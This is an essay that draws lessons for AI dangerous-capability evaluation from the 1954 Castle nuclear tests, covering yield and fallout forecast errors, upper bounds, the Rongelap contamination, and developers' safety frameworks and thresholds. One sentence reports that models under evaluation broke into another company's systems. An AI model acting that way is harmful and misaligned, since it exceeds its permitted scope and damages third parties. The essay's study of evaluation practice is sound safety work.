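# Lessons for AI Capability Evaluation from Weapons Tests Whose Effects Exceeded Predictions

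## How weapons tests were predicted and how AI models are tested before release

The United States exploded nuclear weapons in the open air, under water and in space between 1945 and 1962. Before each test, physicists, weather forecasters and military planners predicted its effects, and several times they were badly wrong. Castle Bravo, a test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954, was the country's largest nuclear explosion. Its fallout, the radioactive particles that fall to the ground after the explosion, reached inhabited atolls within hours (Kunkle and Ristvet, *Castle Bravo*, 2013). Starfish Prime, a 1962 explosion in space above the Pacific, damaged satellites.

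Before companies release an artificial intelligence model, they test whether it could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Their results are forecasts, and developers rely on them much as the planners at Bikini relied on theirs. What should the people who run these evaluations learn from weapons tests in which competent experts were badly wrong?

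### The three steps of a nuclear forecast

A forecast began with the yield, the energy that the explosion would release. Physicists measure yield in kilotons or megatons of TNT, and one megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT. From the yield and the height of the explosion above the ground, other specialists calculated the blast, heat, radiation and fallout at any given place. Planners then considered which islanders, ships' crews, aircraft and instruments would be there. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military body that coordinated research on weapon effects, divided its programme in the same way. One branch sought general laws for blast, heat and radiation, and another studied how targets respond to them.

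Forecasters in the early 1950s predicted fallout by treating the mushroom cloud as a source about fifteen miles in radius. They added together the winds they expected at every height from the surface to about 100,000 feet, allowed for the size of the particles and their spread through the air, and mapped where the particles should land. Where data were lacking, test planners could scale up from a smaller explosion. On May 7, 1945, ten weeks before the first nuclear test, its planners set off 100 tons of conventional high explosive containing a radioactive tracer, to imitate the material that the nuclear explosion would scatter.

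Errors carry from one step of a prediction to the next, but not in proportion. The distance at which blast knocks down a house grows much more slowly than the yield, so a physicist can be far wrong about the yield and still get the damage map roughly right. With fallout, a modest change in the wind can put particles on an inhabited island instead of open sea, so a small error in predicting the effects can lead to a very large error in predicting the harm to people.

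### Best estimates, upper bounds and two kinds of error

For each shot in the 1954 Castle series, the planning papers gave a probable yield and a range around it. The probable yield is a best estimate, the result the forecasters think most likely. The top of the range is an upper bound, the largest result they think possible, which planners use to decide how far away to keep people. Similarly, a traveller might expect the drive to the airport to take forty minutes but allow seventy because it has never taken longer.

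If traffic is heavier than the traveller assumed and the drive takes an hour, the extra half hour covers the delay. This is a parameter error, a wrong number in an otherwise correct account of how something works. But if a bridge on the route collapsed overnight, which the traveller's account didn't allow for, seventy minutes may be no better than forty. This is a structural error, a wrong or missing part in the account itself.

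The distinction matters because an upper bound usually comes from the same calculation as the best estimate. Forecasters set the uncertain numbers to the worst values they find believable and rerun the calculation, so anything missing from the best estimate is also missing from the upper bound. A forecaster with a structural error can therefore be confident in a narrow range that does not contain the truth, and estimating the numbers more carefully will not reveal the error.

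### How developers evaluate a model

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues described the practice in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), when early work on it had already begun. They argued that training tends to give models abilities that developers did not intend or foresee, so developers have to look for them. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it did not behave as intended. They also wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run and use the results to forecast those of the stronger model, the same logic as the 100-ton rehearsal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published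 the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, later listed twelve developers with such policies for their frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

An evaluation starts by identifying a harm that a model might cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible causal path to the harm and can measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier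 Safety Framework* (2026), staff analyse the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then define a critical level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause it.

How dangerous a model is depends greatly on who uses it. Carter Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares each harm to a gate and an actor's skills, money, materials and access to a ladder towards it, to which AI can add rungs. Musheno considers an ability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so the same model may matter little to a novice without a laboratory but a good deal to a group that has one. He wants evaluators to specify the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human and physical obstacles that remain.

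Evaluators can't test the harm itself, so they build tasks that stand in for it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. It can also run what it calls deep dives, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, researchers run laboratory studies, or outside groups make their own assessments.

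The tasks need the model to perform at its best, and evaluators' efforts to bring out that performance are called elicitation. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which would hide its ability, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. It uses the highest settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. Even so, the company regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. Because an evaluation gives only a lower bound, the AI evaluator is worse placed than the planner at Bikini, who had an upper bound, though a flawed one, and could clear an area to match it.

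Evaluators then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the score along with the other evidence when judging whether a model has reached either level. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it relies on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level as a safety buffer.

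Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, need not involve a test score. Anthropic would count it as crossed if, for instance, AI progress ran at double its former rate and automation was a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the normal yearly gain were ninefold (threefold from more computing power, threefold from better algorithms), the doubled rate would yield an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) each year.

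The last step is to put safeguards in place. OpenAI requires them before release for a High model and starting during development for a Critical one. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured similarly. Its treatment of misaligned models, which do not behave as their developers intended, rests on eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. Claim 7 is that the company's analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. A structural error would make that claim false without changing any test score.

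Companies can change what their thresholds commit them to. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's leaders make the final decision. Independent review, in which a forecast or evaluation is checked by people who do not answer to those who made it, does not always happen, and when it does, it supplements the leaders' decision.

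OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in August and September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on an existing test of cyberattack skill. The evaluators worried about contamination, the possibility that the answers had been in the model's training data, so they built a new test from twenty recent software flaws. Experts also had the model try to attack well-protected software. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. It delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened its protections, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released the model on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

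By then OpenAI had found its framework too narrow. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a revision to cover training as well as release. Weeks earlier, models under evaluation had broken into another company's systems, showing that an AI test, like a weapons test, can itself do damage.

### Where errors can enter

An AI evaluation supports a forecast with three steps of its own, and they line up with those of a weapons test.

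| Weapons test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Yield | Score on the test tasks |
| Physical effects | Ability in real use |
| People and equipment within reach | Harm in the world |

A score can overstate a model's ability because of contamination or understate it because of weak elicitation. A perfect score, such as Astra's, also does not show how much harder a task the model could have completed.

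Even a sound score may not carry over to real use. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial of 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. At least for those participants and models, better written protocols did not lead to more completed laboratory work. Later models could do better, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

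Even when a model's abilities carry over to real use, the harm they cause depends on circumstances that an evaluator will not find by testing only the model. A model can produce propaganda at scale for someone who has no audience, and cyber skills help defenders find and repair flaws as well as helping attackers. Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' models already offer when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards.

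Both kinds of error can occur at any of these steps. An evaluator who underestimates how much a better scaffold will improve a model's performance has made a parameter error, which a safety buffer can absorb. An evaluator who fails to list the path to harm that somebody eventually takes has made a structural error, which a wider buffer on the listed paths does not address. The frameworks are open to structural errors because Google DeepMind starts from the paths it can foresee, and OpenAI from those it can identify and measure. OpenAI narrows this gap by keeping a second list for abilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that do not cause severe harm directly, but that list can still include only abilities that somebody has thought of.

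Several kinds of evidence help explain how such errors arise and who catches them. Records of individual weapons tests allow detailed comparisons of forecasts and outcomes, but historians study these tests because they went wrong, so the records cannot show how often forecasts fail. Theoretical calculations can rule out a catastrophe without a test, as they did when physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Scored forecasts do show how often forecasts fail, but they cover other questions and mostly other experts. Controlled tests of AI models are the most directly relevant evidence, though evaluators choose the conditions. Observed incidents occur under unplanned conditions, but they are recorded only if somebody notices them. The records of review bodies help show whether outsiders catch what insiders miss. Applying the weapons cases to AI is an argument by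 analogy, which holds only to the extent that AI testing shares whatever made the weapons forecasts fail.

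## Explosive yields in the 1954 Castle tests: estimates and results

Castle Bravo's designers at Los Alamos gave a best estimate of about 6 megatons, but the explosion yielded 15 megatons. A great deal of that yield came from one form of lithium in the fuel that they had assumed would contribute little.

Most accounts of Bravo mention the lithium mistake and the unexpectedly large yield. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, takes the mistake as a sign of "how grasping their knowledge still was". Pierce (2024), in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes a dossier in which the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, puts the yield at nearly three times the planners' figure, though two and a half times is closer. Some retellings present 6 megatons as the largest yield that anyone predicted, which gives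 the mistaken impression that the experts had never imagined such an explosion.

The designers had little earlier data to work from. Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen device with solid fuel, and Kunkle and Ristvet describe it as an experiment to gather basic data rather than a weapon. The only earlier American explosion above one megaton was Mike, which yielded 10.4 megatons in November 1952.

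The lithium mistake looks like a parameter error, because the designers used a number near zero where a large one belonged. But in practice it behaved like a structural error, since people who believe that part of the fuel hardly matters have no reason to vary its contribution when they estimate how wrong they might be. The task force's original schedule gave Bravo a presumed range of 4 to 8 megatons, which allowed for an error of a third on either side of the midpoint. The actual yield was almost twice the top of that range.

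### The upper bound that the task force requested

Joint Task Force Seven, rather than the designers, ran the test. This combined military and civilian organisation had Alvin Graves of Los Alamos as its scientific director and William Ogle, also of Los Alamos, in charge of its scientific task group. Graves and Ogle had to decide where to put ships, aircraft and people, and they relied on others for the yield forecast they needed to do so.

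In December 1953 Ogle was pressing the designers for an official statement of the expected yield. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he instructed, without waiting for it, that aircraft distances from Bravo and other measures to protect people be based on his own upper estimate, which was higher than 15 megatons.

The designers sent their yield estimates for Bravo by radiotelegram on 18 February 1954, eleven days before the shot and two days before the device reached the islet where it would explode. They gave a most probable yield and, because the task force's scientific staff had asked for one, a maximum. The maximum was a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Bravo produced 15 megatons, which was within the maximum but substantially above the most probable yield.

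So the planners had two upper figures for the same explosion: 8 megatons, the top of the schedule's range, and a maximum nearly twice as high. These need not contradict each other, because the range covers the ordinary spread around an expected result, while the maximum allows for a result that nobody expects but that people might have to deal with. Opinion at Los Alamos may have varied as well. By one account, J. Carson Mark, who headed its theoretical division, speculated before the test that Bravo might exceed the calculated yield by as much as 20%, which would have meant little more than 7 megatons.

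Kunkle and Ristvet's case rests on a dated telegram that the designers sent before the explosion, which is much better evidence than anyone's later memory of having been worried. This matters because a reader might suspect the two of favoring the forecasters. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, and they set out partly to correct what they call the lore of Bravo. The telegram is weaker evidence that the designers took the danger seriously. A physicist who has to name a maximum has good reason to name a high one, because nobody complains about a bound that turns out too high. The telegram also doesn't show that the designers suspected the lithium. They may have covered an error they did not know about by being generous elsewhere, and their margin was small, while Ogle's figure left more room.

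Throughout the Castle series, the task force also based the protection of people on the maximum possible yield and the protection of "things" on the most probable yield. This was sensible because an instrument far enough away to survive any conceivable explosion may record very little from the expected one, and a wrecked building can be replaced.

Bravo's blast reached further than planners expected and heavily damaged installations around Bikini, and a fire on Eneman Island destroyed equipment belonging to two research projects. The rule accepted losses like these, but not the loss of aircraft crews. The distance at which blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so crews who would be safe 20 miles from a 6-megaton explosion would have to be about 27 miles from a 15-megaton one (20 × ∛2.5). Kunkle and Ristvet think that Ogle's caution may have prevented deaths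 in the explosion itself, but they trace the fallout exposure of islanders downwind to a different mistake, which his caution did not address.

### Estimates and measured yields for the six shots

Bravo was the first of seven planned shots, of which the task force fired six. The table lists those six in firing order, with yields in megatons. The estimates come from the task force's schedules, and the measured yields come from Kunkle and Ristvet.

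| Shot | First estimate | Revised estimate | Measured yield | Measured yield ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | none | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee | 8 (device later replaced) | 9.5 (replacement) | 13.5 | 1.4 (against 9.5) |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

The task force replaced the Yankee device with another during the series, so the fair comparison is with the 9.5 megatons that forecasters predicted for the replacement. One schedule lists 2 to 3 megatons for Nectar instead of 1.8.

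Four of the six shots yielded more than the forecasters expected and two yielded less, one of them only slightly. This count alone is weak evidence that weapons designers habitually guessed low, since six tossed coins come up heads four or more times about a third of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the results are not independent. Los Alamos designed all four of the devices that exceeded their estimates, and a laboratory that misjudged its fuel in one forecast may well have misjudged it in the next, so some of the later surprises may have had the same cause as the first.

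Romeo, the second shot, exceeded its first estimate by a larger factor than Bravo did, and Union yielded about twice its estimate in the original schedule. With Union counted at 3.5 megatons and Yankee at 9.5, the first estimates for the six shots total about 26 megatons, while the actual yields totaled 48.

Koon yielded only 110 kilotons, a ninth of its first estimate. It was the only one of the six tests from the University of California Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, a younger rival of Los Alamos. As a ratio, this was the worst forecast of the series, but the error in energy was comparatively small, because a device expected to yield one megaton can fall short by at most one megaton but can exceed its estimate by much more. A shortfall also injures nobody, which must be one reason popular histories of Castle contain so much about Bravo and so little about Koon.

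The six results probably leave out a second failure. Because Koon failed, the task force concluded that a device planned for a later shot would not work as intended either, and cancelled that test although the device was ready. If the test had gone ahead, the series might have ended with four yields above their estimates and three below, and the tendency to underestimate yields would have looked weaker.

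At least four of the Castle tests had yields outside their forecast ranges. The original schedule gave ranges of 4 to 8 megatons for Bravo, 1.5 to 7 for Romeo, and 0.3 to 2.5 for Koon. Bravo and Romeo exceeded their ranges, and Koon fell below its range. The replacement Yankee device had a range of 7.5 to 11.5 megatons and yielded 13.5. Nectar's yield fell within its range. Forecasters could have corrected a simple bias by raising every estimate, but they were also overconfident and needed wider ranges.

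### How the estimates changed after Bravo

After Bravo, the forecasters raised most of their yield estimates. They doubled the estimate for Romeo, raised Koon's by half, and gave Union a range that began above its old estimate. For Nectar, they replaced a single figure with a range of 1 to 3 megatons. The task force officially issued the revised schedule on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon had been fired, but the revised estimates for those two were probably made before the tests. Someone who knew the results would hardly have raised Koon's estimate to 1.5 megatons when it had yielded 0.11, or Romeo's to only 8 when it had yielded 11.

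The revised estimates were more accurate overall, but not for every device. Union's and Nectar's yields fell within their revised ranges. Romeo and the replacement Yankee device each exceeded their revised estimates by about 40%, even though the forecasters had several weeks after Romeo to reconsider Yankee's. The revision made Koon's estimate worse, since the device yielded about a fourteenth of the new figure. The forecasters had learned something from Bravo about similar devices, but they had less reason to apply it to Koon, which came from another laboratory and failed in a different way.

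The task force changed its plans along with the yield estimates. Koon's device was nearly complete at its site on Eneman Island, and planners now doubted that the site would survive the blasts scheduled nearby. They moved Romeo further away, to a barge in Bravo's crater, and brought Koon forward from seventh to third. In effect, they applied the rule about things again, with a higher best estimate.

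Graves and Ogle also cancelled the test of the original Yankee device, which was already assembled, because Bravo's success had made its design obsolete. Kunkle and Ristvet report that Graves gave his superiors a further reason: the device might well have had the highest yield of any US test, and there was too little to gain from such an explosion. Yet the best estimate of its yield had been 8 megatons, with a range of 6 to 10, and Bravo had just yielded 15. Either the laboratory had greatly raised its estimate, or Graves was by then considering the device's maximum possible yield.

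### Asking for the second number

A developer about to release an AI model needs the same two estimates that Ogle needed. The first is how capable the model most likely is, which a good set of test tasks can help to answer. The second is how capable it might be, allowing for what the evaluators have not tried. Because a test score is only a lower bound, evaluators would have to estimate separately how far the model's real ability could exceed it. Google DeepMind's safety buffer is one way to allow for this gap without estimating its size.

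Someone has to ask for an upper bound, because an evaluation team that isn't asked for one may reasonably report only its best estimate. At Bikini the designers calculated a maximum yield because the people responsible for aircraft and crews wanted one, and Ogle had been pressing for a yield statement since December. The request would carry most weight if it came from whoever decides on the release, and it would have to come early enough for the answer to change the safeguards.

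The task force's rule about people and things also applies to AI evaluation. A company can plan its computing capacity or prices around what a model will most likely do, because a mistake costs money, but it should base safeguards against severe harm on the upper bound. That bound is harder to estimate than it was at Los Alamos, because a nuclear device's fixed amount of fuel limits the energy it can release, and evaluators know of no comparable limit on what a model can do. They would have to rely on judgement, and the Castle forecasters' ranges are a reason to set the bound higher than feels natural.

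## Why Castle Bravo's fallout reached inhabited islands

Ogle's high upper bound on Bravo's yield kept aircrews at a safe distance. The people of Rongelap, an atoll more than 100 miles east of the explosion, depended on the fallout forecast, which predicted no danger to any inhabited atoll in the northern Marshall Islands. Bravo exploded at 6.45 a.m. on 1 March 1954. By late morning, white, powdery fallout was settling on Rongelap's coconut palms and breadfruit trees, and schoolchildren walked out of class into it.

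### The missing debris from Mike

The forecast failed largely because of what planners had concluded from the Mike test of November 1952. An explosion of several megatons lifts its debris through the troposphere, the lowest layer of air, and into the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics. Rising warm air keeps the troposphere well mixed, but in the stratosphere the air gets warmer with height, so little of it rises or sinks, and fine dust can stay there for months. Dust from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption circled the earth at least twice and coloured sunsets around the world.

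Some planners expected the debris of a very large nuclear explosion to stay in the stratosphere for a long time, an idea that Kunkle and Ristvet call stratospheric trapping. They thought that by the time the particles came down, the winds would have scattered them widely and most of their radioactivity would have decayed, so they would harm nobody.

The Mike test seemed to support the idea that the stratosphere would trap debris. The explosion left a mile-wide crater in the reef at Eniwetok, yet instruments on the surrounding islands detected only traces of fallout, and searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. This was a null result, meaning that people looked for an effect and did not find it. Believers in trapping concluded that the other 95% was in the stratosphere.

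The debris missing from the Mike measurements could have dropped into the Pacific rather than stayed in the stratosphere. As Wellerstein points out in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), the wind carried Mike's fallout over open ocean, while the monitoring seems to have covered only islands. In a later essay, he reproduces a map of the Mike fallout that covers just the upwind edge, which makes the contaminated area look far smaller than it was. A null result is good evidence only if the search would probably have found the effect had it been there, and instruments upwind of the explosion would have found little in either case.

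In December 1953, before Bravo, the members of Project Sunshine, a study of radioactive strontium around the world, met and concluded that if Mike's debris had fallen out, nobody had been taking measurements that would have detected it. Kunkle and Ristvet call this a very important conclusion but record no resulting change to the Bravo forecast.

### How the forecasters calculated the danger area

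The forecasters first had to decide where the radioactive material would start falling. Scaling up from earlier tests, they expected Bravo's cloud to rise almost 100,000 feet, well into the stratosphere. But they assumed the dangerous fallout would come from a cylinder 15 miles across that reached only to the base of the stratosphere. They then traced the particles down through the forecast winds in the usual way, at 5,000 feet per hour.

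Because there had been so few large explosions at ground level, the forecasters added three margins they had not used for smaller tests. They counted 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6. They included particles as small as 70 micrometres across, about the width of a human hair, where earlier studies had stopped at 100. Smaller particles fall more slowly and drift further, so including them was enough on its own to double the danger area. The forecasters also widened the area by 15 degrees on each side, instead of 10, to allow for particles spreading as they travelled.

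| Assumption | Earlier practice | Bravo forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of significant fallout | 6 hours | 12 hours | Reached Rongelap Atoll within 5 hours and continued for another 12 |
| Smallest particles counted | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres | Particles up to 500 micrometres fell on Rongelap |
| Extra spread on each side | 10 degrees | 15 degrees | Upper winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees |
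| Width of the source | no separate margin | 15 miles | About 100 miles |

These were serious precautions, but each concerned debris in the troposphere. A particle falling at 5,000 feet per hour takes 12 hours to fall from 60,000 feet, the base of the stratosphere. By doubling the fallout period to 12 hours, the forecasters therefore included debris only up to that height. They had considered debris from higher up but reasoned that it would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to matter.

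That reasoning holds for fine dust, but Bravo exploded on a coral reef. The fireball drew up ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated it with radioactive material and carried it past 115,000 feet in about five minutes. Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the cloud was 75 miles across and still growing, and photographs show debris already falling from its base. To reach the ground within five hours from 60,000 feet, particles had to fall at an average of at least 12,000 feet per hour, more than twice the speed the forecasters had assumed. Wellerstein considers coral about the worst material for such a test, because it shatters easily into pieces large enough to fall back quickly.

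The task force knew that detonating a bomb on land made fallout worse, and it fired four of the six Castle shots from barges partly for this reason. Bravo had to be fired on the reef because the scientists wanted to measure it through pipes that ran more than half a mile to a recording station on the next island.

Graves and General Percy Clarkson, who commanded the task force, concluded within weeks that the source of the fallout had been about a hundred miles across. Kunkle and Ristvet roughly check this by moving the edge of the forecast danger area outward by about 40 miles, which is roughly how much the real cloud's radius exceeded the forecast one. The enlarged area includes Rongelap and Rongerik, an atoll further east where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. Rongelap Island had been about 40 miles outside the original line.

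The forecasters made a structural error by leaving out the part of the cloud that produced most of the fallout. No reasonable adjustment to their numbers for the rest of the cloud could have made up for the omission.

### What a smaller explosion would have done

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the same atolls even if its yield had been near the best estimate instead of two and a half times as large. They argue that the height and shape of a cloud depend only weakly on yield, so the smaller explosion would still have produced a huge stratospheric cloud. Their main example is the Union test, whose yield of 6.9 megatons was close to what the designers had expected of Bravo. Union's cloud reached 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

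All five of the Castle tests at Bikini put measurable fallout on Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce survey figures for the total dose that someone who stayed on the atoll throughout would have received: 180 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) from Bravo, 3.4 from Union and 6 from Koon. Koon released less than a hundredth of Bravo's energy, but like Bravo it exploded on land, and it left more fallout on Rongelap than Union, which exploded on a barge. Yield was evidently not the main factor, although the winds also differed between tests.

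This is good evidence that a smaller Bravo would have contaminated Rongelap, but not that it would have done so as badly. Union's cloud was little more than half as wide as Bravo's at the same age, a larger difference than Kunkle and Ristvet allow. In the fallout reconstruction they trust most, the inhabited islands lie at the extreme edge, where a narrower cloud might have deposited much less fallout. But if the fallout had kept the same pattern and decreased in proportion to the yield, a 6-megaton explosion would have left Rongelap with about 72 roentgens, compared with the 3.9 that the task force allowed its own personnel.

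### What reviewers questioned before the test

The belief that the stratosphere would trap most of the debris from a very large explosion met resistance, but it also had support within the task force. In March 1953 Elbert Pate, the staff weather officer, proposed relaxing the rule that high-altitude winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands. He argued that wind direction mattered less than dry weather because most of the debris would stay in the stratosphere. William Cowart, a senior staff officer, heartily agreed and took the idea to Graves.

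The task force kept the safety rule because its planners assumed that, without definite proof, "confidence could not reasonably be placed in significant trapping". This was sound judgement, which makes it harder to understand why they calculated the danger area as if nothing harmful could fall from the stratosphere. Nobody seems to have applied the same doubt to that calculation.

Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, gave the planners a specific reason for doubt in July 1953. In a letter to Graves about Pate's theory that large explosions might set off storms, he reported that some fallout might have come from the stratospheric part of Mike's cloud. Graves took the criticism of the storm theory seriously, and Clarkson eventually withdrew the report that contained it. But the planners regarded stratospheric fallout as more of an academic question than a safety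 problem, because of a calculation that such particles would take over 12 hours to land. That calculation came from the same fallout theory that Plank's observation bore on.

In 1953 Thomas Shipman, the head of the health division at Los Alamos, raised the more general objection that forecasters could hardly predict the shape and position of the fallout from a very large explosion. He wrote that "there can never be any positive assurance" that no fallout would land on inhabited islands. His warning influenced only the plans for evacuating islanders after a test if the radiation made it necessary.

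The review continued into the last hours before the shot. At the midnight briefing, the forecasters expected nearly calm air at around 10,000 feet. To be cautious, they assumed a wind of 10 knots towards Rongelap and Rongerik, and concluded that it was too slow to carry fallout that far. The commanders discussed Rongelap and Wotho as the nearest inhabited atolls, and moved the smaller, slower ships from 30 miles off Bikini to 50. Kunkle and Ristvet show that this layer of air had almost nothing to do with the fallout on the atolls. A particle would fall through it in an hour or two, drift at most 20 miles east, and then meet the trade winds, which would carry it back.

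### Evacuation before Mike and after Bravo

In 1946, before two much smaller explosions at Bikini, the US Navy moved the people of Rongelap, Wotho and Eniwetok because nobody knew where the fallout would go. Planners were just as cautious before Mike. They kept the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship for three days. The islanders went home after surveyors found no radiation above normal background on Ujelang.

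Castle's planners decided not to evacuate anyone in advance. A 1953 policy paper described the dangers feared from Mike as apparently unrealistic, mentioned cuts to the services' budgets, and said that "every effort should be made to eliminate the necessity for evacuation". The Navy's Pacific command also thought that moving islanders beforehand was politically undesirable. The null result from Mike thus supported the theory behind Bravo's forecast and also made advance evacuation, the one precaution that did not depend on that theory, look excessive.

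Clarkson still warned the Pacific command in December 1953 of a remote possibility that harmful fallout would reach inhabited atolls. The command refused to supply ships for an emergency evacuation, and the task force planned to use the destroyers that guarded the test area. The task force also offered badges to record the islanders' radiation doses, but the Navy declined to distribute them.

Commanders took more than a day to recognise the emergency. An automatic radiation meter at the weather station on Rongerik could register no more than 0.1 roentgens per hour. *Castle Series, 1954*, a history for the Defense Nuclear Agency, reports that its owners had set it for the low levels they expected so far from the explosion (Martin and Rowland, 1982). The needle went off the scale at 2.50 in the afternoon, and the servicemen radioed the news. But a cloud-tracking aircraft that commanders believed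 to be near Rongerik had reported no radiation, and they trusted the aircraft's report over readings taken by untrained men. They did not learn until days later that the crew had stayed near Bikini too long and had never flown past Rongerik.

According to Martin and Rowland, by evening headquarters did not know where the cloud was or where it had been, and was not greatly concerned. Most of the debris from the earlier Mike test had never been found either, and no harm had resulted. Staff cancelled a later tracking flight, and at 10 p.m. they drafted a reply assuring the men on Rongerik that the fallout should pose no significant hazard. By then, commanders had requested two aircraft to survey the atolls, but the requests sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours.

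Captain Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor, reached Rongerik on a supply flight the next morning and began evacuating it on his own initiative. A quick survey found up to 2.4 roentgens per hour at ground level, 24 times the meter's maximum reading. A destroyer and a seaplane evacuated the people of Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, about two days after the fallout began, and another destroyer evacuated Utirik on 4 March.

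Commanders did not evacuate the roughly 400 people of Ailuk, further south. They expected a lifetime dose there of just under 20 roentgens, which was below the limit for the aircrews who flew through the clouds to take samples. Kunkle and Ristvet criticise this comparison, because the crews were trained volunteers who did not consume contaminated food or water. Two more destroyers were available, and an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the islanders' dose to about a third.

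### Injuries on the islands and at sea

The table gives Kunkle and Ristvet's estimates of external radiation, except for the Japanese crew's dose, which comes from the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The figures leave out doses from radioactive material that people swallowed or breathed in.

| Group | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuated |
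|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Rongelap people fishing at Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | about 400 | 13 over a lifetime | no |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | 290 | sailed home |

Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that Bravo overexposed about 665 island residents. The groups on the atolls add up to that figure, so most of the people Bravo overexposed stayed on a contaminated island.

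Many of the Rongelap people felt sick, and 18 of the 64 from the main island arrived at the naval base on Kwajalein with itching or burning skin and eyes. Over the following weeks some lost hair, their blood counts fell, and burns appeared where fallout had touched bare skin, worst on the tops of their feet. Their blood counts began to recover in April. Doctors found no signs of acute illness in the people of Utirik, who went home in June.

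The people of Rongelap did not return until June 1957. Their doctors had advised in 1954 that they should receive no more radiation for at least 12 years, but on the island they still received about eight times the normal background dose. Even Kunkle and Ristvet think it is debatable whether the islanders should have returned so soon.

Writers disagree about how far the long-term harm extended. Wellerstein says the Marshallese suffered quite a lot of it. Thomas Hamilton and colleagues found more thyroid lumps among islanders on atolls closer to Bikini and thought radioactive iodine from the fallout was the most likely cause. Kunkle and Ristvet compared Hamilton's results with the fallout measured on each atoll instead of with distance. They found a clear excess only on Rongelap, where 37% of those examined had lumps, against about 6% elsewhere. They estimated that fallout caused roughly 25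 of the 142 cases Hamilton's team had recorded. Measured fallout is a better guide than distance to how much iodine people took in with food and water, but it is still a rough one. There were also so few people on the worst-hit atolls that this comparison could easily miss a moderate increase.

The Americans on Rongerik had lowered blood counts and a few mild skin burns. Martin and Rowland report small burns on 37 sailors from two ships, and badge readings of 85 to 96 roentgens for three men who worked on small boats at Bikini. Later examinations of the most exposed men found essentially nothing wrong. The average exposure for the whole task force over the test series was about 1.7 roentgens.

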